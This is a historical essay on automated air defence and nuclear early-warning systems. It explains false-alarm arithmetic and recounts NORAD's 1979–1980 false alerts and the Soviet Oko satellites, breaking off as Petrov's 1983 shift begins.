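# Can machines exceed human judgement in combat? The record of automated defence systems, 1960–2026

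## What automated defence systems decide and how their errors are counted

An automated defence system uses sensors, computers and often weapons to detect an incoming attack and either help people respond or respond without them. Armed forces run two main kinds. Nuclear early-warning systems use radars and satellites to watch for long-range missiles and send reports to a command post, where officers judge whether a reported attack is real. Tactical air defence systems protect a ship, a base or a city against aircraft, missiles and rockets. Their computers also aim the weapons and, in some modes, fire them.

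*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies the Mark 56 as the first automatic air defence system. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory developed it during the Second World War. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 prompted the US military to automate its larger air defences, and the threat of atomic air attack then sped up the work. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems.

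### From detection to firing

An engagement has four steps: detect, classify, decide and fire. To detect an object, a radar sends out radio signals and picks up their reflections. A computer joins successive reflections into a track, a running record of one object's position, course and speed. To classify the object, the computer compares its track with criteria that engineers stored in advance. SIPRI found that these criteria are generally just trajectory and velocity.

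The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that serves as a warship's last line of defence, selects targets by their motion. Its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls between a lower and an upper limit. An object that meets all three conditions becomes a target, but the checks do not establish what it is. When several objects qualify, a close-in gun generally fires at the most imminent threat. Iron Dome, the Israeli system against rockets and missiles, works out where each one will land and whether it is worth intercepting.

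Many missile defence systems include IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. SIPRI notes that IFF can positively identify only friends. A contact that does not answer may be an enemy, a civilian aircraft without the military code, or a friend with a broken transponder. Crews therefore load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into the system and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Close-in guns like the Phalanx seldom have IFF.

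Even when the label is correct, the decision to shoot depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire. These may, for instance, let a crew fire in self-defence or reserve the decision for a higher headquarters.

The mode determines how much of this the computer does. The table follows the breakdown in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on Hawley's 35 years as a US Army engineering psychologist working on air defence.

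| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
| Classify | Computer labels the track; crew add outside information and apply the rules of engagement | The same, if the crew have time |
| Decide | Nothing fires until an operator authorises it | The system fires unless an operator stops it |
| Fire | Missile steers itself to the target; operator can still abort it in flight | The same |

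Only the third row differs substantially, but that difference reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator freezes, looks away or cannot decide, semi-automatic mode lets an attacker through, while automatic mode fires, whatever the target turns out to be.

Some systems, such as Patriot, offer both modes. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run in automatic mode because there is no time for anything else. On Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, crews keep the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. But NAVSEA, the command that oversees the Navy's ships and combat systems, says operators still select the weapon.

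Academics describe the same distinction as one between a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who can stop one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, such as a Phalanx in automatic mode. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous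 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), which also reports that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist. A miss is a failure to detect or stop a real threat. If a false alarm leads a crew to shoot at their own side, the result is fratricide.

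A battery can easily eliminate either error alone, by never firing to avoid hitting a friend or by firing at everything to avoid sparing an enemy. The Pentagon's directive reflects this in its definition of failure, under which minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets".

Somebody has to pick a threshold between those extremes. On the Phalanx, for example, crews can adjust the lower speed limit by hand. If they raise it, the gun will ignore more slow aircraft, but it will also ignore a slow missile. If they lower it, the gun will engage the slow missile, but also some aircraft that have strayed off course. As long as harmless and hostile objects overlap in speed, no setting removes both errors. Only better information does that, such as a second measurement on which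 the two groups overlap less.

### Why most alarms can be false

How far to believe an alarm depends on the base rate, which is the share of everything the system observes that is a real threat. The base rate is not a property of the sensor. Bayes' rule gives the relation, where the vertical bar means "given".

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(alarm) covers both ways of getting one: P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack).

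Suppose that an attack begins on 1 day in 100,000, that a warning sensor detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 1,000. (The numbers are for illustration. Nobody knows the true base rate of nuclear attack.) Then the probability that an alarm is real is

0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1%. Counting days makes this less mysterious. In 100,000 days, about 274 years, there will be one attack, which the sensor will almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. The officer on duty has no way to tell from the alarm alone which of the 101 this one is. An officer who dismissed every single alarm would be right 99% of the time, and would also be useless.

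Could the engineers just raise the threshold? They could, at a price. Suppose the sensor boils each day down to one reading, the readings on quiet days and on attack days follow two bell curves of equal width, and the alarm sounds above some chosen level. Moving that level, with the same sensor and the same base rate, gives this:

| False alarms | Attacks missed | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
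| 1 quiet day in 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 quiet day in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 quiet day in 10,000 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 1 quiet day in 100,000 | 12.5% | 47% |
| 1 quiet day in 1,000,000 | 25% | 88% |

By the time most alarms are trustworthy, the sensor misses between an eighth and a quarter of all attacks.

Adding a second sensor can make warnings much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and fails independently, and a warning is treated as serious only when both sensors raise the alarm, false alarms coincide about once in a million days, or 0.1 times in 100,000 days. A real attack sets off both sensors with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The chance that a double alarm is real is therefore 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.1), or about 91%, while the share of missed attacks rises only from 1% to 2%.

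The 91% figure holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent, so anyone who confirms a warning with a second instrument needs to know what the two have in common. If a shared fault causes all the false alarms on both sensors, such as a bad component that serves both or a natural event that fools both, the second alarm adds no information and the chance that the warning is real drops back to about 1%. If just 1 false alarm in 100 comes from a shared fault, the chance that a double alarm is real falls from 91% to 47%. If it is 1 in 10, the chance falls to 9%.

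The same arithmetic applies to a missile battery. If a sector contains 500 friendly aircraft and one enemy, and the IFF system fails on 2% of friends, ten friendly aircraft and the enemy will not answer the query. A crew that treated silence as proof of hostility would shoot down all eleven.

When to fire depends on how bad each error would be as well as on the probability that the object is hostile. If letting a hostile object through is 100 times as bad as shooting a harmless one, a crew that wants to minimise expected loss should fire whenever the chance of hostility exceeds 1 in 101, or roughly 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should fire only when the odds are better than even. Safeguard, a 1970s American system for defending against nuclear missiles, was designed to fire readily for good reason. Breaking Defense, a defence news outlet, notes that almost every contact in the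 upper atmosphere would be hostile and that a single miss could kill millions. Patriot took over much of Safeguard's automatic firing logic but works lower down, where friendly aircraft are common, so the same logic can be reckless there even if the code has no errors.

### Three meanings of "exceeding human judgement"

The claim that a machine exceeds human judgement can mean that it reacts faster, classifies more accurately on a defined task, or weighs circumstances nobody specified in advance. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

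Few dispute that automated defence systems are fast. The British Rapier system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, and SIPRI cites reports that Russia's S-400 can engage more than 36 targets at once. Even Hawley, who is very critical of how the US Army used automation, accepts that many ballistic missiles arriving at once could overwhelm operators who have to approve each shot. But a fast decision can be wrong, and automatic firing leaves people less time to notice the mistake.

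A test can show whether a computer or a crew is more accurate at a defined task if both classify the same tracks. The task needs fixed categories, such as ballistic missile and aircraft, and answers that someone can check afterwards. The result holds only for the mixture of tracks in the test. If the base rate (the proportion of tracks that are real threats) changes, a sensor that works exactly as before will produce a very different share of true alarms. The enemy also has every reason to create tracks that the test left out. The Pentagon's directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

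People are supposed to be better than machines at using context. If a fast track heading for a ship does not answer the IFF query, it is hostile on the stored criteria. But an officer on board may know something the software was not written to consider, such as that a friendly squadron took damage an hour ago and one of its pilots is flying home without working electronics. Hawley calls this weakness brittleness, the failure of automated systems in situations their designers did not anticipate, and he says that operators are left to resolve the ambiguous cases "if they have the time and expertise to do so". People can use context that nobody specified in advance, but a tired crew with one minute left may not use it, or may use it badly. Someone who already expects an attack can read a harmless track as the start of one.

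A fair comparison between a person and a machine gives both the same task and the same information, and counts both wrongful shots and missed threats. The record of a computer that only labels tracks can't be compared with that of a captain who has to decide whether to kill. If an officer could telephone another radar station and the computer had only its own sensor, the officer's better answer mostly shows the value of a second sensor, which accounted for the entire increase from 1% to 91% in the example above. Counting only wrongful shots makes whoever is most reluctant to fire appear to have the best judgement, even if they miss real threats.

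Real incidents rarely meet these conditions. In most of them a person supervised a machine, so the outcome depended on both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation generally changes what people do and does not merely replace them. A crew prone to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output without checking it, may formally make a decision but add nothing to it. Hawley regards an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice. The records are also lopsided, because investigators write reports on airliners and friendly jets that were shot down, but hardly ever on the thousands of contacts that a crew and its computer correctly left alone. An error rate cannot be calculated without counting those contacts.

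## False alarms in American missile warning, 1960–1980

A partial count of false alarms in American missile warning covers January 1979 to June 1980. In that period, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about signals or equipment changes that posed no threat, and 147 more about detections that might have been missiles heading for North America, roughly one every four days. Four alarms went up to senior officers, and none of them was an attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported these figures in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* after an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, on which both senators sat. In two of the four cases, no satellite or radar had detected anything, and the missiles existed only in the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters whose officers had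 to judge whether an attack was real.

### From the sensors to the command posts

A Soviet land-based missile (ICBM) needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of either missile's rocket motors shortly after launch. PAVE PAWS, a radar that watched for submarine missiles, would detect those within minutes. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of large radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, would detect the ICBMs a few minutes after that. Because satellites measure heat and radars track solid objects, a natural event that causes a false alarm in one will rarely cause one in the other. The two-sensor calculation above depends on this independence.

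Four command posts monitored the warning data: NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and ICBMs from Nebraska; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays for submarine missiles, one fed by sensors and one by NORAD, but had only NORAD's analysis for the BMEWS radars.

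NORAD also constantly sent filler messages to check that its communication lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts.

An alarm could escalate through three levels of telephone conference. A missile display conference linked the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior officials, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered the first measures to protect bombers and command aircraft. A missile attack conference brought in the president, but as of 1980 nobody had convened one. According to a declassified 1977 White House table published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference would become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD rated its confidence in the threat as medium or high.

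Two of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had reported the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the coast. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) adds that Odom had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

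The other case, on 15 March 1980, began with four genuine launches near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, where Soviet forces were training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the computed "fan" of one missile, the area it might reach, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the launches, and the officers had to work out where a real missile was going.

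### The Moon, a relay station and the Sun

On 5 October 1960 the BMEWS radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its maximum alert level until officials found that the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to come back, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. If the computer matches the late echo to a recent pulse, it places the object a few thousand kilometres away instead of 384,000. The radar's designers hadn't prepared the computer for echoes from the Moon.

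On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC) simultaneously lost its lines to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) and to the early-warning radar site at Thule, Greenland. A surprise attack might have had the same effect, so SAC alerted its bomber crews. Planners had counted on the lines following separate routes, but all of them ran through a single relay station in Colorado, where an overheated motor had caused the failure.

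During the Cuban missile crisis, on 28 October 1962, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The predicted time of impact passed with no explosion. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that the false warnings of that October stayed virtually unknown for many years. Much of what historians know about them comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

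On 23 May 1967, a burst of radio noise from the Sun disrupted all three BMEWS sites at once. It looked like deliberate jamming, which commanders could have taken for the start of an attack, until Air Force solar forecasters traced it to a flare. As with the relay station, a single cause had disabled several instruments, so their simultaneous failure was not evidence of Soviet action.

### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

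The fullest contemporary account of the best-known false alarm is a secret report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Odom forwarded it to Brzezinski twelve days after the event (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

The false alarm began when a test scenario showing an attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on NORAD's warning display. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. Staff in Cheyenne Mountain couldn't immediately tell that the attack was false, and started the procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

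Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong, because they had their own lines from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles, although the display had over 200 of them in flight. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference judged the attack spurious, and nobody escalated to the next level of conference.

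By then ten fighters had taken off from bases in the United States and Canada. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary aboard.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) also writes of a full alert. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says only that the underground launch centres of the Minuteman ICBMs received a preliminary warning. That is consistent with Brown's account if the warning did not change anyone's alert status, but the other two accounts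 contradict his. Brown's account is more credible on this point. He had a motive to play the incident down, but he was writing in secret to a president who could check, and when bomber crews did start their engines the following June, he told Carter so.

The accounts also disagree about how the simulated attack reached the live screens. Newspapers, working from Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, repeated this in his memoirs, and Forden also repeats it. The National Security Archive calls this story a distortion. It says engineers were testing NORAD's main warning computer, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the data crossed into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. The U.S. Space Force likewise describes a scheduled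 test of new warning software, with a simulated world war running on an off-line backup system. Some sources, such as the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* and the headline of a later National Security Archive release, give only timings or missile counts.

| Account | How the data got in | Missiles shown | How the alarm ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, in the report Odom forwarded | A test scenario entered the live system | Over 200 from submarines | Conference called it spurious in under 6 minutes |
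| Forden | Someone inserted a training tape | A massive strike, no number | Officers checked the raw data within minutes |
| Gates, as the National Security Archive quotes him | Someone loaded exercise tapes | 250, then 2,200 | One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter |
| Air Force Historical Foundation | Test data crossed to the live side for 3 minutes | No number | NORAD ruled out an attack after 8 minutes |
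| Later National Security Archive release | Not in the headline | 1,400 | NORAD reached a conclusion after 8 minutes |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Brown's 200 submarine missiles could be part of a total of 1,400. His six minutes end with the conference's verdict, and the eight minutes end with NORAD's formal assessment. (The headline with the 1,400 figure actually has NORAD concluding that an "Attack Was Underway", the reverse of what Brown and the Foundation report. A dropped "no" would explain it.)

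The official papers closest to the event suggest that test data leaked into the live warning system. Brown wrote of a test scenario, and Hart and Goldwater of simulated data. However, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in March 1980 that he did not know whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault, and NORAD never managed to reproduce the exact failure. The distinction matters because loading the wrong tape would be one person's mistake, whereas a leak from a test would mean that the country's live warning computer was also being used for testing. NORAD had anticipated this problem. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer, but that the request had failed for "lack of funds".

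Gates seems to have attached a telephone call about the June 1980 alarm, along with its missile numbers, to the story of the November tape. In his account, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning, reports about 250 missiles and then 2,200, and calls a third time to say that other systems show no launches. UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., but Forden has it starting shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began between two and three in the morning in Washington, its displays showed 200 missiles and later 2,020, and Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored the conference.

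Brzezinski reckoned that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The officers took about six minutes to dismiss the November 1979 alarm. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, some of them doubted the warning from the start because tension with Moscow was low.

Soviet leaders learned of the incident from the American press, if not earlier. On 14 November the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had a point. He wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

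### The November repair and two leaks in March

Brown had assured Carter that the incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and advance warning to everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data was sent out as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March a PAVE PAWS radar on the West Coast, not yet in service, was running simulations when its computer matched one simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite link, an operator in Australia received a wrong instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent the test data on as genuine.

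No forces reacted to either test. Before the second, NORAD had briefed all users 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights and kept a telephone line open between the command posts, so users immediately recognised the data as a test. The rule that Brown described had failed to keep test data out of the system, but because of it people knew not to believe the data.

### June 1980: the number 2

The next fault, on 28 May 1980, happened without a test. The display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles and the one at the alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Both cleared after a few seconds. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

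Six days later the fault came back and persisted. A reconstruction of the night of 3 June on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces draws on the senators' report, Brown's memoranda and NORAD's timeline, which appears in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*. All times below are local to Washington, and the sources sometimes differ by a minute.

| Time | On the screens | People and aircraft |
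|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | SAC phones NORAD, which sees no launches (only the senators mention this call) |
| 2:27 | | SAC orders all alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's display clears | NORAD reports all clear; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
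| 2:39 | Soon afterwards, probably at the Pentagon: 220 ICBMs, all of which have already landed | Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 2:49 | | Pentagon duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally rules out an attack |
| 2:57 | | Conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

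The national airborne command post at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, taxied into position but did not take off. Its Pacific counterpart took off even though NORAD had already called the data false, and it flew for several hours. According to Forden, Minuteman crews again received a preliminary warning.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater in interviews that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers reached this conclusion because the sensors showed nothing, the sequence on the displays did not look like any attack a planner would order, and different posts were seeing different numbers. About 14 minutes after the first warning, 220 ICBMs had supposedly all landed and nobody had reported an explosion, so the attack must have been easy to doubt.

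The November display had been more dangerous in this respect, because people had designed it to look like a Soviet attack. Forden notes that its numbers formed a recognisable pattern, while those in June did not. An officer's sense of what is plausible works well for spotting random errors, but much less well for spotting a good simulation or deception. In November, the officers used sensor data to prove that the alarm was false.

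The alarm went on for 32 minutes, longer than an ICBM takes to arrive, and accounts differ on why it lasted so long if everyone knew the data were false. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer used the late threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everybody understood there was no threat. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* calls this explanation "way too generous" and argues that the officers had a checklist for attacks that didn't cover a display they did not trust. Because of the conference, the Pacific command aircraft took off, as procedure required, about ten minutes after NORAD had called the data false.

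NORAD then restored its computers' 3 June configuration to see whether the error would recur. It did, on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and a few seconds later the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first display, SAC sounded its klaxon, and crews again ran to their aircraft and started engines. The duty officers held a display conference, NORAD ruled out an attack, and the officers ended the conference four minutes after the first false number appeared. SAC stayed on alert until the seventeenth minute. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written the same day, confirms that some SAC crews turned over their engines and that the national airborne command post stayed where it was.

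The Pentagon told reporters that both alerts had lasted three minutes before other information showed them to be false. That is a fair figure for how quickly officers recognised the data as false, but in the first incident forces stayed on alert half an hour longer. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* quotes a spokesman's more revealing comment about the engines: "S.A.C. responds automatically."

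### How one chip produced thousands of missiles

Investigators traced the June alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, the device that put NORAD's finished analysis into message form for the other command posts. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros in the filler messages with 2s, so "000" missiles could become "002" or "200". In binary code, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one circuit wrongly putting out a 1 is enough to cause the change. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* points out that 2s can't account for the 6 missiles on one display or the 9,000 on another. But 6 and 9 each differ from 0 by only two bits, so a chip that garbled more than one bit at a time could have produced them.

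NORAD was of little help at first because of where the fault was. The faulty chip handled data after NORAD had analysed it, on its way to the other posts. Those posts received false reports of hundreds of missiles, while the displays in Cheyenne Mountain, where the crew were best qualified to recognise the error, showed none. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), his August report to Carter, Brown wrote that the NORAD crew had no way to inspect what they were sending. They had assumed that everyone else saw what they saw.

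Brown blamed the missing monitor, the failed circuit and programs that did not check well enough for errors. He thought that if engineers had corrected any one of the three beforehand, the false alerts would not have happened or would have ended sooner.

The checks could miss errors in two ways. A simple check adds one bit to a group of bits so that, for example, the number of 1s is even. This catches one wrong bit but can miss two, because the second error can make the number even again. The 427M also removed the checks and added new ones as a message moved from one part of the system to the next. If a number changed in between, the message could leave with a valid check despite the error.

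The remedy was a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the whole message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. With a well-chosen divisor, a 16-bit remainder, which is a common length, catches every burst of errors up to 16 bits long and misses about 1 in 65,000 completely scrambled messages. Brown kept the 427M out of its main role for another three months to have the check installed, and NORAD meanwhile ran its warnings through a backup computer. He wrote that without the check, the same failure would very likely put false missiles on the screens again.

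Nobody found out what had physically gone wrong inside the chip. Several laboratories examined the tarnish on its pins and ruled it out as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had tested the chip and could not make it fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The 427M contained 552 circuit boards of generally similar design, built to commercial rather than military standards.

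### Brown's assurance and the official findings

On 13 June 1980 Brown conceded to Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally produce misleading indications. But Time quotes him as saying there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information, because of what he called "human safeguards". A month later he warned the president to expect another false alert one day from some unrelated malfunction.

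Hart and Goldwater largely agreed with him. They thought the June incidents had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people had caught the electronics' errors. A team of outside computer experts told Brown that the two June events "by themselves" could not have led to an improper use of nuclear weapons.

"By themselves" is a more careful phrase than "no chance", because the human safeguard consisted largely of officers comparing one machine's output with another's. In November and in both June alarms, the satellites and radars were working, the direct lines to SAC and the Pentagon were open, and the raw data were clean. Brown himself wrote in his memorandum of 7 June, now in the National Security Archive, that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, and that the duty officers knew from the beginning that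 the alarm was probably false because no such readings appeared. The incidents don't show how the same officers would have judged if the direct lines had been down, or if the sensors had picked up a real Soviet test launch at the wrong moment. Soviet tests were common, and Brown told Carter in a memorandum of 13 June, also in the Archive, that a few of them each year could look worrying enough for SAC to alert crews or start engines.

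The senators also worried about missing a real attack. They noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy who could cause a few false alarms might teach the crews to dismiss a true one. Hart and Goldwater also defended SAC's engine starts as prudent. Bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape, starting an engine commits nobody to an attack, and ignoring a real warning could have lost the whole force. The reasoning about thresholds in the previous section supports taking a minor, reversible step on weak evidence.

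Before June, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, whatever its source. After the repairs, under most conditions the officer first had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data. According to NORAD's timeline, SAC would hold its forces back until NORAD reported at least medium confidence or the direct data showed missiles.

NORAD also replaced the filler message with one that gave only the state of the line and had no space for missile numbers. It installed alarms that alerted its own crew whenever a real warning message left Cheyenne Mountain, and programs that checked outgoing messages against the incoming data. The command posts set up a standing telephone link called Voice Tell, so that an officer could overrule a false display by speaking to the other posts. Most of these measures gave people a second source to compare with the first,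 or a faster way to compare them. The separate test computer finally began work on 29 September 1980, in a building away from the mountain.

The deeper complaints were about money and management. The Air Force had split responsibility for the warning system among four commands. It bought the computers under the same rules as machines for payroll and leave records, so a system conceived in 1968 did not enter service until 1979. Hart and Goldwater wanted one commander in charge of the equipment. They also wanted the officers who judge whether an attack is real to stay separate from those who respond to it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that the new test site and message checks should prevent both kinds of false alert from recurring. It added that NORAD should no longer have to use the Pentagon's standard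 command computers, because they could not meet its needs.

GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony given to Congress that September, reported that the warning system still relied on incompatible computers and that its central command post was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply. According to Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command cited by the National Security Archive, warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer set off alert measures.

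## Soviet and Russian missile warning, 1983–1995

The Soviet Union began building missile-warning radars in 1963. A radar on Soviet soil could detect an American missile only after the missile rose above the horizon, which left at most 15 minutes before impact. In 1972 engineers proposed adding satellites that would detect a missile's exhaust almost immediately after launch and roughly double the warning time. These satellites, known as Oko (an old Russian word for "eye"), went on combat duty in 1982. The next year they gave a false warning of an American nuclear attack. NORAD's computers had also given false warnings, in 1979 and 1980, but the Soviet one came from a sensor, so the officer on duty could not expose the error just by comparing the computer's output with the raw data.

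### How Oko watched for launches

Oko's sensors could not pick out a rocket's flame against sunlit ground and cloud, so the satellites could not detect launches by looking straight down. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that the designers instead had each satellite look past the edge of the Earth at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against dark space. This required the satellite to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out.

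Each satellite followed an elongated orbit, at altitudes from about 600 to 39,700 km, and could observe the American missile fields for roughly six hours a day. Four satellites could barely provide 24-hour coverage. The designers wanted nine, mainly so that several would observe the fields at once and sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, would not blind them all at the same time.

According to Podvig, Oko was meant only to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to strike back. Planners did not require it to detect missiles launched from submarines, or a few isolated launches.

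The early satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and these explosions destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Podvig's list of launches and failures indicates that seven satellites were working during the September 1983 alarm, though several accounts mention nine. He dates the first full set of nine to 1987.

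Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) concluded in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, above northern Europe, where it was dark. When the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the Sun. The shallow viewing angle normally protected the sensor, because reflected sunlight had to cross so much air that little infrared got through. Light reflected from high clouds crosses less of that air. These clouds usually scatter light in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the Sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. The glare would have resembled the glow of a missile's exhaust, and each new cloud that caught the light would have looked like another launch.

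The three researchers call this a guess, and they inferred the clouds rather than finding a record of them. It fits other accounts of the software. Podvig blames programs that could not cope with reflections, and RFE/RL says the program meant to filter them out failed. In 1984 the Soviet Union placed a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. Glare that obscured one view would now leave the other clear, which gave the system some of the independence between sensors that the two-sensor calculation requires.

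### The night of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, aged 44, commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the Oko control centre south-west of Moscow. He was standing in for a sick colleague. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time on the system's algorithms and took regular shifts to stay familiar with it.

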